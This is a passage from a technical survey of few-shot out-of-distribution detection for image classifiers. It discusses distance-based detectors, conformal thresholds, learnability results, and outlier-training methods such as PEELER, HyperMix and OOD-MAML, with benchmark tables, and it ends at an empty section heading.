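Five photographs of pugs could be examples of the class "pug", "dog" or "small pet". Even a perfect estimate of their centre wouldn't determine whether the detector should accept a Labrador. In *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, Tenenbaum and Xu discuss the same problem for a child who hears "dog" applied to a black Labrador.

People can often infer how far a class extends from a few examples. Spencer, Perone and colleagues describe experiments in which people who saw one Dalmatian called a "fep" applied the word to all dogs, while people who saw three Dalmatians applied it only to Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain this as an inference that combines the examples with prior knowledge of plausible meanings. Suppose one dog photograph in a hundred shows a Dalmatian. If "fep" meant "dog", the chance that three random examples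 would all be Dalmatians would be one in a million, so "Dalmatian" is a much better guess. Spencer and colleagues dispute this explanation and attribute the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison.

A detector could make the same calculation, but it would need to know how the user chose the examples, because someone who labels five photographs of their own pug may well mean "dog". The detector would also need a list of plausible classes. If the pug is on a sofa in all five photographs, the same calculation favours "pug on a sofa" over "pug", and people reject that reading only because they know it isn't a sensible category.

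The calculation is also weaker when the alternatives are similar in size. If French bulldogs made up a fifth of the class, five random examples would still include none of them 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so their absence is only weak evidence that they don't belong. Their absence from 50 random examples would be strong evidence. More labels therefore help to settle the extent of a class if they are a fair sample of it, though a single Labrador with the same label could help more than dozens of extra pugs.

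The other classes in the support set also help. If pugs and Newfoundlands are separate classes, neither label can mean "dog". But the ecologist's five animals include only one deer, so nothing in the support set shows whether a fallow deer should count as a roe deer.

Benchmarks also contain ambiguities. *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) points out that MiniImageNet inherits from ImageNet both images with several objects and classes that are nearly synonyms. People can usually work out which images belong together, even when some labels are wrong, by relying on concepts they already have. A few-shot model has to distinguish classes it has never seen.

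### The known classes are unfamiliar too

The feature extractor is trained before anyone chooses the known classes, so pugs and Labradors may be equally new to it. A detector therefore can't reject an input just because it is unfamiliar. Kvinge and colleagues cite earlier work in which a version of MSP for prototype classifiers struggled with this task, and they compared five detectors that use distances instead.

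The simplest method, MinDist, scores a query by its distance to the nearest prototype. LCBO trains a small network to score query-prototype pairs. Background detection assigns a constant distance to the "none of these" option and includes it in a softmax with the distances to the prototypes.

Kvinge and colleagues' own method, GROOS, replaces that constant with the distance to a fixed point g, normally the origin of the feature space, which represents the data in general. An extra linear layer lets the network arrange the classes around it. For this to work in every episode, the features of an image from class n must satisfy

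distance to cₙ < distance to g < distance to every other prototype.

The first inequality makes the detector accept a pug when pugs are in the support set, and the second makes it reject the same pug when they aren't. Some arrangements of g and the class prototypes make it impossible to satisfy both. If g is at 1 on a line and two prototypes are at 0 and −1, an image from the class at −1 would have to be below 0 to satisfy the first inequality and above ½ to satisfy the second. In a two-dimensional example, training with g spread the classes out around it like spokes. A variant, Centered GROOS, sets g to the average of all the support and query features, so it needs a batch of queries.

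All the tests used five classes with five examples each, and half the queries were unknown. In the first column below, training and test classes both come from CIFAR-100. In the others, the network trained on ImageNet classes and then met new classes from the dataset named. The figures are AUROC in percent:

| Detector | CIFAR-100, trained on CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot | Aircraft | Textures | Fruits |
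|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinDist | 88.6 | 95.0 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 59.4 | 72.7 | 95.3 |
| LCBO | 84.7 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 65.3 | 89.0 |
| Background | 86.9 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 71.8 | 89.8 |
| GROOS | 90.2 | 95.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 75.2 | 91.2 |
| Centered GROOS | 88.4 | 95.0 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 61.8 | 82.3 | 96.2 |

GROOS leads when the training and test data match, but it does worse than plain distance on four of the five unfamiliar datasets. Centered GROOS scores highest on all of those except Omniglot, though its lead on Aircraft is smaller than the reported variation of 4.7 points.

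The high scores on ImageNet are less impressive because Kvinge and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, so the network had seen the "novel" classes before. When they used a small four-layer network instead, MinDist fell from 95% to 71% on ImageNet, and from 89% to 67% on the CIFAR-100 test with matching training data. On the same CIFAR-100 test, LCBO went from the worst of the five methods with the larger network to the best with the smaller one, at 76%.

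With five examples per class, the best score was 96% on Fruits but only 62% on Aircraft, probably because the network's features distinguish kinds of fruit well and models of aircraft badly. More labelled aircraft would improve the prototypes but would not change the features.

### Where to put the cut-off

A detector also needs a threshold, and the support examples are the only labelled members of the known classes available to set it. An obvious rule is to accept anything no further from the prototype than the furthest support example. Support vector data description (SVDD), an older method for learning a single class, uses nearly the same rule. It accepts anything inside the smallest sphere that contains all the examples.

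With five examples, such a rule is much too strict, because each example pulls the prototype towards itself. The expected squared distance from a support example to its own prototype is dσ²(1 − 1/K), which is 512σ² in the illustration, compared with 768σ² for a new member of the class. The furthest of the five would typically be at about 545σ², so the detector would reject practically every genuine query. The problem is less extreme with real features, which vary mostly in fewer directions, but even with 20 equally important directions the rule would reject about half of the genuine queries.

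Leave-one-out scores mostly remove this bias. Each score is the distance from a support example to the prototype computed from the other K − 1 examples. The expected squared distance is then dσ²(1 + 1/(K − 1)), or 800σ² with five examples, slightly more than the 768σ² for a new member. The method can't work with one example per class, because leaving it out leaves nothing to average.

Another option is to train the feature extractor so that one rule suits every class. *Meta Learning for Few-Shot One-class Classification* (Dahia and Pamplona Segundo, 2020) did this with SVDD and with a simpler version that uses the ordinary prototype. It replaced the sphere's hard edge with a probability that depends on squared distance, and trained on many small tasks. Each test task had five examples of one known class, and half the queries belonged to that class, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On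 CIFAR-FS, accuracy was 68% with the prototype and 65% with SVDD. On MiniImageNet, accuracy on the validation classes never rose above 50%.

Giving these models ten examples at test time instead of five made no measurable difference, possibly because all distances to the prototype shrink as K grows, so a rule learned with five examples is wrong for ten. In the illustration, a cut-off of 818σ² is halfway between the two groups when K = 5 and rejects 85% of the outliers. The same cut-off would reject only 38% of them when K = 10, so better prototypes can make a detector worse unless the threshold changes too.

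Classes may also need different thresholds. Roth and Wagle's detector learned a single weight for the distances to all classes, so it couldn't account for some classes being more varied than others. They suggest also giving it the average distance within each class, but warn that this average would be noisy with few images and useless with one.

### What five examples can guarantee

Conformal methods turn scores into a decision with a guaranteed limit on false rejections. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, describe the standard version. Score n calibration examples from the known class, count how many look at least as unusual as the query, and compute

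p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).

A genuine query is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so a detector that rejects whenever p ≤ 5% will reject a genuine query at most 5% of the time. This holds for any score, provided that the query and the calibration examples come from the same distribution.

The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1). A guarantee of at most 5% false rejections therefore needs at least 19 calibration examples. With five, p can never fall below 1/6, so the best limit that still lets the detector reject anything is about 17%. The table shows how this limit and the distances in the illustration change with K:

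| Examples per class | New member | Support example, own prototype | Support example, left out | Gap to outliers, in standard deviations | Lowest limit on false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280σ² | 0 | – | 1.4 | 50% |
| 5 | 768σ² | 512σ² | 800σ² | 2.3 | 17% |
| 10 | 704σ² | 576σ² | 711σ² | 2.5 | 9% |
| 20 | 672σ² | 608σ² | 674σ² | 2.7 | 5% |
| 100 | 646σ² | 634σ² | 646σ² | 2.8 | 1% |

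The last column assumes that all K examples can serve for calibration. In the standard version they can't, because the examples used to build the prototype are unusually close to it. A "full" conformal method solves this by including the query in the average too, so that it is treated like the support examples. Leave-one-out scores also use every example. In one version, Hennhöfer and Preisach measure the query and the omitted example from the same prototype, which makes their expected distances equal. But reusing the examples breaks the symmetry that the proof requires, so they describe the resulting p-values as heuristic approximations.

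Even the exact guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that might have been drawn, although it applies to sets of any size, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. If the ecologist has a fixed prototype and sets the cut-off at the largest of five fresh calibration distances, the average false-rejection rate is 17%, but the chance that the cut-off rejects more than 30% of badgers is 0.7⁵, also about 17%. To be 90% sure of a rate below 5%, the ecologist would need 45 calibration photographs. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) makes the same objection to the usual guarantee when data are scarce, and adjusts the cut-off to account for variation between calibration sets.

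Pooling the ecologist's 25 photographs would allow a limit of about 4%, but that limit would apply only to the five animals taken together. If hares vary much more than the other four, the largest calibration distance will belong to a hare. A cut-off at that distance would reject about one new hare in six and almost none of the other animals.

### Learning the threshold from other tasks

In *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021) avoid the limit by using other tasks to learn how to set the threshold. For each image, their method returns every class that passes a conformal test. They tested it on MiniImageNet with ten classes and 16 examples of each. With a target of 95%, ordinary conformal prediction returned all ten classes every time, because 16 calibration examples can't produce a p-value below 1/17, or 5.9%.

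Their version trains a second network to predict the cut-off from the leave-one-out distances in the support set, then uses a separate group of tasks to correct for errors in those predictions. At the same 95% target, the method returned 3.8 classes on average and included the right one 95% of the time. This guarantee also holds only on average, this time over tasks, and requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. That assumption can fail in practice, and the threshold that Jeong and Kim carried over from base classes seems to have missed its 95% target by a wide margin on MiniImageNet.

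Fisch and colleagues included no unknown inputs, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how often such inputs would be accepted. At a 90% target, the average image passed the test for 2.85 classes. The right class accounts for 0.90 of those, which leaves 1.95 across nine wrong classes, so each wrong class accepted about 22% of the images. An unknown image from the same dataset would probably be treated like an image from a wrong class. If five known classes accepted it independently, at least one would do so 71% of the time. That is close to the 70% that Mehta and colleagues measured for MSP on MiniImageNet with 90% of known inputs accepted, although the networks and the number of examples differ. A well-set threshold controls how many known inputs the detector rejects, but it doesn't make unknown inputs any less similar to known ones.

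### What theory says about learning from known examples alone

OOD detection needs outside assumptions, however good the algorithm. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) concludes that there might be no algorithm that works in every OOD detection problem, even with unlimited data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows why detection can fail even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. Suppose the known inputs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 except at one point, and all the unknown inputs fall at that point. No finite sample of known inputs reveals where that point is.

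Detection becomes learnable if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs are separated by at least a known distance τ. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a known in-distribution example, so it never accepts an out-of-distribution input and rejects fewer in-distribution ones as the examples accumulate. If the size of the class also has a known limit, some fixed number of examples is enough for any such class. Without that limit, the detector still learns eventually, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

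The fixed number can be enormous. In 640 dimensions, covering a ball of radius 2τ takes at least 2⁶⁴⁰ balls of radius τ. This is a worst case, and real classes are probably much simpler, but a proof that a class is learnable gives little reason to expect that five photographs will be enough to learn it.

Garov and Chaudhuri also consider convex classes, where every point between two members belongs to the class too. The detector can then accept any point inside the region enclosed by its badger examples without ever accepting a boar, and under a further condition on how the known inputs are distributed, it learns as the examples accumulate. But five examples enclose a region with at most four dimensions, so in a space of 640 features a new badger would almost certainly fall outside it and be rejected.

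For near-OOD inputs, with no minimum gap, they prove that detection is learnable if the density of either the known or the unknown inputs changes smoothly enough. The detector must know the degree of smoothness in advance, just as it had to know τ. Labelled examples can determine the extent of a class once these assumptions are made, but they don't supply the assumptions. In few-shot detection, the natural source for them is the base classes, which show how wide classes tend to be and how far apart they usually lie. This works only if the new classes have similar widths and spacing, and aircraft models apparently don't for a network trained on ImageNet.

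## Training the model to reject, using unused classes or synthetic outliers

Ordinary meta-training leaves most of the base classes unused in each episode. A 5-way training episode on CIFAR-FS or MiniImageNet draws 5 of the 64 base classes. The other 59 contain 35,400 images that, according to their labels, belong to none of the episode's classes. These images are near-OOD examples, so a model can learn to reject inputs during training without anyone having to collect outliers.

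The best methods for training a model to reject unknown images raise AUROC by about 2 to 4 points over the same kind of model trained only to classify. The evidence is weaker for synthetic outliers than for unused classes. Most tests of both approaches take their unknown images from the same dataset as the training classes, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of unknown images.

Outliers drawn this way suit the few-shot task because the set of known classes changes between training episodes, as it does at test time. Otters may be known in one episode and outliers in the next, so the model can't succeed by memorising that otters are unknown.

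### A binary classifier for known and unknown

Kvinge and colleagues trace the task to a 2019 manuscript by Kuan-Chieh Wang, Paul Vicol and others, *Out-of-distribution detection in few-shot classification*. The manuscript proposed the MinDist and LCBO scores and added a loss term that trains the model to recognise queries from outside the support set. In 2020, Wang gave a talk on the subject at an ICML workshop, *Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For text, Tan and colleagues developed what they call an OOD-resistant prototypical network in 2019.

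Mehta and colleagues included the out-of-episode classifier (OEC), which comes from Wang's work, in their comparison. In their version, a query's score is s = log p, where p is its largest class probability. A sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score into an estimate of the chance that the query is known. The loss is −log σ(s) for a known query and −log(1 − σ(s)) for an out-of-episode query.

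The formula σ(log p) simplifies to p/(1 + p). With five classes, p lies between 20% and 100%, so the estimated chance that a query is known lies between 17% and 50%, and the classifier never rates an image as more likely to be known than unknown. This doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. But the loss for an outlier simplifies to log(1 + p), which is at most 0.69, so the penalty for accepting an outlier with complete confidence is small.

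### Uniform labels and high entropy

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every known class the same probability when the input is an outlier. The loss for an outlier x is the cross-entropy with a uniform label:

L(x) = −(1/N) · Σₙ log p(n | x).

*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) credits the method to a 2019 paper by Hendrycks and others, and reports that a modified loss does better on both images and text. The outliers usually come from a separate dataset, such as WikiText-2 for the text classifiers in that paper. Mehta and colleagues assume no such dataset is available, so they use out-of-episode images instead and weight them the same as the known queries.

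A close alternative is to maximise the entropy of the class probabilities by minimising Σₙ p(n | x) · log p(n | x). *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency* (2021) describes this loss as widely used among methods that train on stand-in outliers, which it calls "pseudo-unseen" samples.

Both losses reach their minimum when each of the five classes has a probability of 20%, but their gradients differ greatly when the model confidently assigns an outlier to one class. The table shows the gradient of each loss with respect to the outlier's largest logit, which measures how strongly training pushes that logit down. It assumes the other four classes share the remaining probability equally.

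| Largest probability for the outlier | Outlier exposure | Entropy | OEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

Outliers that the model accepts with 99% confidence most need correcting. Outlier exposure corrects these most strongly, while the other two losses barely correct them. This may help explain why, with the hypernetwork, outlier exposure improved on plain MSP more than OEC did, except in the ten-shot MiniImageNet test, where both did slightly worse than plain MSP. OEC also lowered classification accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 points in those tests, whereas outlier exposure raised it slightly. However, the OEC figures come from a reimplementation, and the original may have behaved differently.

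For a prototype classifier, equal probabilities mean equal distances to all the prototypes. The loss therefore teaches the network to place unknown images between the prototypes, the only place MSP can detect them. To do this in every episode, the network must put each image at the same distance from the prototypes of all the classes it doesn't belong to. This is possible for the 64 base classes because their means can all be equally far apart in a 640-dimensional feature space.

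But such an arrangement would discard the information that otters look more like badgers than like buses, which a network probably needs to place new classes sensibly. Nothing guarantees that foxes, badgers and boars will also end up equally far apart. In Mehta and colleagues' five-shot test on CIFAR-FS, outlier exposure lowered a prototype classifier's AUROC and classification accuracy by about 2 points each. That result fits this explanation, though the next method also used prototypes and gained from training on outliers.

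### PEELER: an entropy loss and a learned spread

PEELER, from Liu and colleagues, draws ten base classes per training episode and puts five in the support set. Queries from those five contribute the ordinary classification loss, and queries from the other five contribute the entropy loss.

Liu and colleagues argue against the older approach of adding one extra "unknown" class to the classifier, because it requires the feature extractor to group all unknown images in a single cluster. This is difficult when the images may have nothing in common. Their method, PEELER, gives each known class its own cluster and treats any image that falls outside these clusters as unknown.

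The method also replaces plain distance with a scaled version that has a separate weight for each feature and class:

d(x, n) = Σⱼ aₙⱼ · (fⱼ(x) − cₙⱼ)².

A large weight aₙⱼ means that members of class n should vary little in feature j. A second network g outputs one weight per feature for each support image, and the class's weights are the averages over its K images. Because g learns from the base classes, it can predict a class's spread from a single image, which is not enough to estimate variance directly.

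On MiniImageNet, with AUROC in percent, the two additions had these effects:

| Version | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot | 10-way 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and plain distance | 58.94 | 66.00 | 71.32 |
| With the entropy loss | 60.94 | 67.92 | 72.23 |
| With learned weights | 58.66 | 66.50 | 71.31 |
| With both | 61.66 | 69.85 | 74.97 |

Learned weights alone barely improved rejection, although they raised five-way classification accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points, possibly because weights that differ between classes make the classifier overconfident about distant images. Suppose an image is at a squared distance of 100 from two prototypes, and the weights are 1 for one class and 0.9 for the other. The scaled distances are 100 and 90, and the softmax gives the second class more than 99.99% of the probability. Training on outliers penalises this overconfidence, which would explain why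 the weights improve rejection only with the entropy loss.

The printed margins of error are little help in judging these differences. Nearly all of them are about one hundredth of the score beside them, and confidence intervals aren't normally proportional to the score. The entropy loss improved AUROC in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.7 points, and that consistency is more convincing than any single gap.

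The 10-way scores are higher in every row, including the row with no outlier training, so the entropy loss doesn't explain most of the difference. Besides the greater variety of known classes, training may contribute. The 10-way models seem to have trained on ten known classes per episode, and larger training episodes also helped Snell and colleagues.

The entropy loss helps less when data is plentiful. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with all 64 MiniImageNet base classes as known classes, each with 600 images, and treated a random subset of the classes as unknown in each episode. Adding the loss to a model with learned weights raised AUROC from 81.1% to 82.1%. On CIFAR-10, with six known classes and the same network, it raised AUROC from 83.1% to 84.0%. Switching from an ordinary softmax classifier to a prototype-style one had already raised AUROC by about 4 points on both datasets.

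### HyperMix: training on double exposures

HyperMix adds two kinds of blended image to the hypernetwork classifier of Mehta and colleagues. Both use Mixup, a standard technique that averages two images pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion.

ParamMix blends pairs of support images during meta-training. The hypernetwork outputs a vector of classifier weights for each blend as well as for each original image, and the final weights of a class are a weighted average:

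wₙ = Σₛ yₛₙ · h(f(xₛ)) / Σₛ yₛₙ.

Here h is the hypernetwork and yₛₙ is the share of class n in image s. A blend that is 70% badger and 30% fox therefore counts 0.7 towards the badger weights and 0.3 towards the fox weights.

OOE-Mix blends a query image from a known class with an image from an out-of-episode class. The known image keeps its usual label, the outlier's label gives every known class equal probability, and the blend's label is the weighted average of the two. With five known classes and equal shares, a blend of a badger (known) and a bus (outlier) has a target of 60% for badger and 10% for each other class. With the best settings on CIFAR-FS, about two thirds of the blends were between 42% and 58% known image. The model learns to lower its confidence as the known share of an image decreases, mostly from images that are about half known.

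All the models below use MSP as the score. The figures are AUROC in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 10-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-shot | MiniImageNet, 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 78.38 | 81.42 | 72.70 | 75.24 |
| Outlier exposure | 81.68 | 83.14 | 73.81 | 74.84 |
| ParamMix | 79.24 | 82.23 | 73.87 | 75.46 |
| OOE-Mix | 81.11 | 84.08 | 74.75 | 76.66 |
| HyperMix (ParamMix and OOE-Mix) | 82.43 | 83.20 | 75.03 | 77.50 |

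HyperMix beats the classification-only model in all four columns, by 1.8 to 4.1 points. Its lead over plain outlier exposure is smaller. On CIFAR-FS, the lead is 0.8 points with five examples per class and 0.1 with ten, both within the variation between training runs. On MiniImageNet, it is 1.2 and 2.7 points. Much of the benefit on CIFAR-FS therefore comes from using out-of-episode outliers, which earlier methods already did.

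Blending improves classification more consistently. OOE-Mix was 1.3 to 2.4 points more accurate than outlier exposure in all four tests. Rejection remains poor whichever method is best. With five examples per class and a threshold that accepts 90% of known images, HyperMix accepts 54% of the unknown images on CIFAR-FS and 66% on MiniImageNet.

ParamMix adds little to OOE-Mix. Adding it gained 1.3 points in the five-shot CIFAR-FS test but lost 0.9 in the ten-shot one. On MiniImageNet, the chosen settings draw the mixing proportion from a Beta(0.1, 10) distribution, whose mean is 1%, so an average blend is 99% one support image and 1% another. The small gains there can hardly come from mixing classes. They could come from the extra copies of the support images or from chance differences between training runs.

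Mehta and colleagues suggest that HyperMix's two parts protect against different outliers, with ParamMix smoothing the boundaries between known classes and OOE-Mix controlling what happens outside them. They tested this on CIFAR-FS by using blends as the unknown inputs. On blends of two known classes, ParamMix had an AUROC of 65.9%, OOE-Mix 61.0% and HyperMix 62.0%. On blends of a known class and an outside class, the scores were 80.6%, 83.5% and 83.4%. The parts do behave differently, but HyperMix mostly behaves like OOE-Mix and recovers only a fifth of ParamMix's advantage over OOE-Mix on blends of known classes.

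### What happens when some support labels are wrong

In their tests with wrong support images, Mehta and colleagues paired each known class with one outside class, so that all the wrong images of "badgers" might show boars. This is harder than random errors, because the wrong images agree with one another. The clean column repeats the ten-shot results, which are the likely match:

| Dataset and training | Clean | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
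|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, classification only | 81.42 | 79.93 | 77.35 | 72.17 | 63.88 |
| CIFAR-FS, outlier exposure | 83.14 | 81.60 | 78.46 | 72.70 | 64.55 |
| CIFAR-FS, HyperMix | 83.20 | 81.94 | 79.69 | 74.87 | 66.36 |
| MiniImageNet, classification only | 75.24 | 73.75 | 71.04 | 66.77 | 60.13 |
| MiniImageNet, outlier exposure | 74.84 | 73.09 | 70.30 | 65.87 | 59.64 |
| MiniImageNet, HyperMix | 77.50 | 76.02 | 74.09 | 69.67 | 62.55 |

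Results worsen by only about 1.5 points when one image in ten is mislabeled, but by 15 to 19 points when four in ten are. HyperMix beats the classification-only model by 2.0 to 3.1 points at every noise level. Since it was already about 2 points ahead with clean labels, it seems to be a slightly better detector in general, but not much more resistant to wrong labels.

In the worst case, so many support images are mislabelled that no training method could do much to help. If four of ten "badger" photographs show boars, the prototype moves 40% of the way from the badgers' centre to the boars', and a typical badger is then only a little closer to it than a typical boar. The labels give almost as much evidence that boars belong to the class as that badgers do. An ecologist with ten photographs per class would gain far more from checking the labels than from changing the loss.

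### OOD-MAML: learned fake images

Out-of-episode images are available only during training, but OOD-MAML, from Jeong and Kim, also creates outliers when a new task arrives. Liu and colleagues had earlier tried generating outliers in few-shot tests, adapting a method that trains an image generator to produce examples of no known class. Its AUROC on MiniImageNet was barely above chance, at 52% with one example per class and 53% with five.

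OOD-MAML avoids a generator by building on MAML, a form of meta-training that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. It divides a five-class task into five yes-or-no tasks, such as "badger or not". Training on five badger photographs alone would fail, because a network that always answers "badger" has a perfect score. The method therefore supplies a few fake images, usually three or five, as examples of "not badger". For each class, it works as follows:

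1. Start from the learned network weights θ and the learned fake images u, which are the same for every task.
2. Update θ by gradient descent, with the real images labelled 1 and the fake images labelled 0.
3. Change each fake image in the direction that makes the updated network more wrong about it: u′ = u + β · sign(∇ᵤL). L is the classification loss, and β is a learned step size for each pixel.
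4. Update the weights again, using the real images and both sets of fake images, u and u′.

Step 3 turns general-purpose fakes into outliers that are hard for the network to distinguish from this class. Training on them should tighten the boundary around the class. In meta-training, Jeong and Kim test each adapted network on 25 real images of its class and 25 from other classes, then use the errors to improve θ, u and β. So this synthetic method also relies on unused base classes to learn which fakes are useful.

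All five networks score each query. If every score is below the threshold, the answer is "OOD"; otherwise, the query goes to the class with the highest score. Adding a sixth animal requires adapting only one more network.

The adversarial step (step 3) appears to improve accuracy. On one-class MiniImageNet tasks, the full method correctly accepted or rejected 70% of queries, compared with 67% for random images with step 3 and 61% for random images without it. On CIFAR-FS, the figures were 79%, 74% and 64%. But all three versions used the same network, which had been trained with the learned fakes, so the random images were at a disadvantage.

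Jeong and Kim also illustrate the effect with a network adapted to sunflowers. It first gave one motorcycle image a 98.7% chance of being a sunflower, but only 26.7% after training on the adapted fakes. One of the paper's reviewers reasonably called this experiment a bit anecdotal.

### A nominal 95% threshold that accepted 56%

The main evidence for OOD-MAML is the share of unknown images it rejects at a threshold meant to accept 95% of known ones. On MiniImageNet it rejects 68%, while the three score-based detectors it is compared with reject 12% to 18%. But that threshold accepted only about 56% of known images, judging by the detection accuracy on the same balanced queries.

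The same method gives acceptance rates for the other thresholds that Jeong and Kim report:

| Threshold for OOD-MAML | CIFAR-FS, known accepted | CIFAR-FS, unknown accepted | MiniImageNet, known accepted | MiniImageNet, unknown accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to accept 95% | 80% | 45% | 56% | 32% |
| Meant to accept 98% | 89% | 57% | 73% | 51% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 87% | 54% | 60% | 36% |

The competing detectors came much closer to their target on MiniImageNet, accepting 88% to 92% of known images. A detector that rejects nearly half of the known images will also reject more unknown ones, so the gap between 68% and 18% comes mostly from different thresholds.

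A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Jeong and Kim's paper raised this type of problem before publication. In the submitted version, the other detectors had thresholds set for 95% acceptance, while OOD-MAML used a fixed 0.5. The reviewer warned that this difference could make the comparison unfair and recommended a 95% threshold for every method. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer was "happy with the updates", and the meta-review encouraged Jeong and Kim to address the feedback in the final version. There, they reported results at nominal 95% and 98% thresholds and moved the results for 0.5 to the supplement.

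The revised comparison still didn't set every detector's threshold the same way. The competing detectors' thresholds came from the support set of the test tasks, while OOD-MAML's came from the base classes the network had trained on. The network probably scored images of those classes higher than it would score images of novel classes, which would make the threshold too strict for the novel ones. On MiniImageNet, the revised threshold accepts fewer known images than the fixed 0.5 that the reviewer objected to.

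The quality of the ranking can still be estimated. If known and unknown scores follow bell curves of equal width, OOD-MAML's results at all three thresholds imply an AUROC of about 67% on MiniImageNet and 75% to 77% on CIFAR-FS, which is respectable for a network with only four or five convolutional blocks.

The comparison with other detectors can't be fixed in the same way. For ODIN applied to an ordinary MAML classifier, the 95% results on MiniImageNet imply an AUROC of 54%, while the 98% results imply 72%. Its reported rejection rate also rises from 12% to 17% when the target goes from 95% to 98%, but loosening one detector's threshold can't make it reject more images from the same set of queries. Jeong and Kim may well have improved on these detectors, but their reported results don't establish that.

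### The training outliers resemble the test outliers

Mehta and colleagues criticise ordinary outlier exposure because a model can overfit to its training outliers, while the unknown inputs it meets in use are unpredictable. The same criticism applies to their own test, because the training outliers are unused classes of CIFAR-FS or MiniImageNet and the test outliers are other unused classes of the same dataset. The test classes are new, but their images have the same size, source and style as the training outliers, and the same rule determines what counts as unknown. PEELER's main few-shot test and OOD-MAML's tests have the same design.

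The experiments of Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the choice of training data matters. On Omniglot, all five of their detectors had an AUROC of about 99% when the network had trained on other Omniglot characters. Training on ImageNet photographs instead lowered the AUROC by 14 points for MinDist, the plain distance score, by 31 for LCBO, and by 40 for background detection.

The pattern is milder on CIFAR-100, where GROOS lost 16 points and MinDist lost 8.5. All the detectors did worse when the dataset changed, so unfamiliar features explain part of the loss, but the detectors that depended most on training tended to lose more.

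PEELER provides some evidence in the other direction. Liu and colleagues tested their one-shot model on 101 videos, where the task is to find the frames that don't show a particular object. The support set was one to three frames that did. With one labelled frame, PEELER misclassified an average of 5.9 frames, compared with 11.1 for an earlier method that also needed labelled examples of irrelevant frames. With three, the averages were 1.4 and 3.2. The unknown frames are nothing like an unused MiniImageNet class. But the known frames all come from one video and show one object, so they vary much less than photographs of different badgers, and Liu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the threshold.

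Resemblance isn't always a drawback, because if the ecologist's unknown animals look like some of the base classes, training on those classes is the right preparation for rejecting them. A more practical worry is that most randomly drawn outliers are too easy to reject. Bai, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that detectors trained with auxiliary outliers may still perform poorly on the unknown inputs most similar to the known classes.

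If 3 of the 59 unused base classes look much like a given known class, an episode that draws five unused classes at random will include at least one of those three only 24% of the time. Over PEELER's 30,000 training episodes, the network would still be trained on them often. This may be why Liu and colleagues saw little change in AUROC when they varied the number of unknown classes per training episode from one to ten. But if none of the base classes resembles a badger, sampling more of them won't provide a hard outlier for badgers.

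A fairer test would keep one trained model and change only the source of the unknown queries. For a CIFAR-FS model, the queries could come from unused test classes, then from photographs of similar objects in another dataset, then from digits or textures. If outlier training improves rejection in general, its advantage over the classification-only model should persist across all three sources. If it mainly teaches the model what an unused CIFAR class looks like, the advantage should shrink on the other two.

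### Outliers made from the known images

Several later methods derive their outliers from the known data, so they don't need unused classes. Dionelis and colleagues generate samples at the boundary of the known distribution and combine them with a small number of real outliers. *LoCoOp* (2023) uses the parts of a training photograph that are unrelated to its label, such as the background. For the ecologist, the trees behind a badger would serve as examples of "not a badger". This method needs no extra images and works with one photograph, but woodland is much easier to reject than a boar standing in it.

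Fang and colleagues create synthetic outliers from text. Their method, which builds on CLIP, learns text prompts that represent unknown inputs alongside prompts for the known classes. Some of the unknown prompts have fixed labels, and others adapt during training. The method also learns a separate threshold for each class, because some classes, such as hares, may vary more than others, such as badgers.

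*BootOOD* (2025) creates outliers by applying simple transformations to the features of known images, and needs no outside data. It targets unknown inputs that are similar in meaning to the known classes. It relies on neural collapse, a tendency for the features of each training class to gather tightly around the class mean, with vectors of similar length.

*BootOOD* isn't presented as a few-shot method, and its reliance on neural collapse would be a problem in an episode. Neural collapse describes the features of classes the network was trained on, but the ecologist's five animals are new to it. Their features may be widely scattered, so a transformed badger feature could land where a real badger's would. The base classes could show how large a transformation must be to leave a typical class, but the synthetic outliers would then depend on the same assumption as the real ones, that new classes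 resemble the old.

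## Nearest neighbours and unlabelled queries: a second test of simple against specialised methods

Training on outliers raised AUROC by only a few points over maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning* (Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on MiniImageNet and tieredImageNet. Its results suggest that scoring each query by its distance to the nearest support images improves on MSP by at least as much, with no extra training. The best method with specialised training for rejection did only slightly better than nearest neighbours, and one did much worse. The highest-scoring method overall used all the unlabelled queries together, but later tests suggest that this kind of advantage depends on many of those queries coming from unknown classes.

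### One frozen network and one preprocessing step

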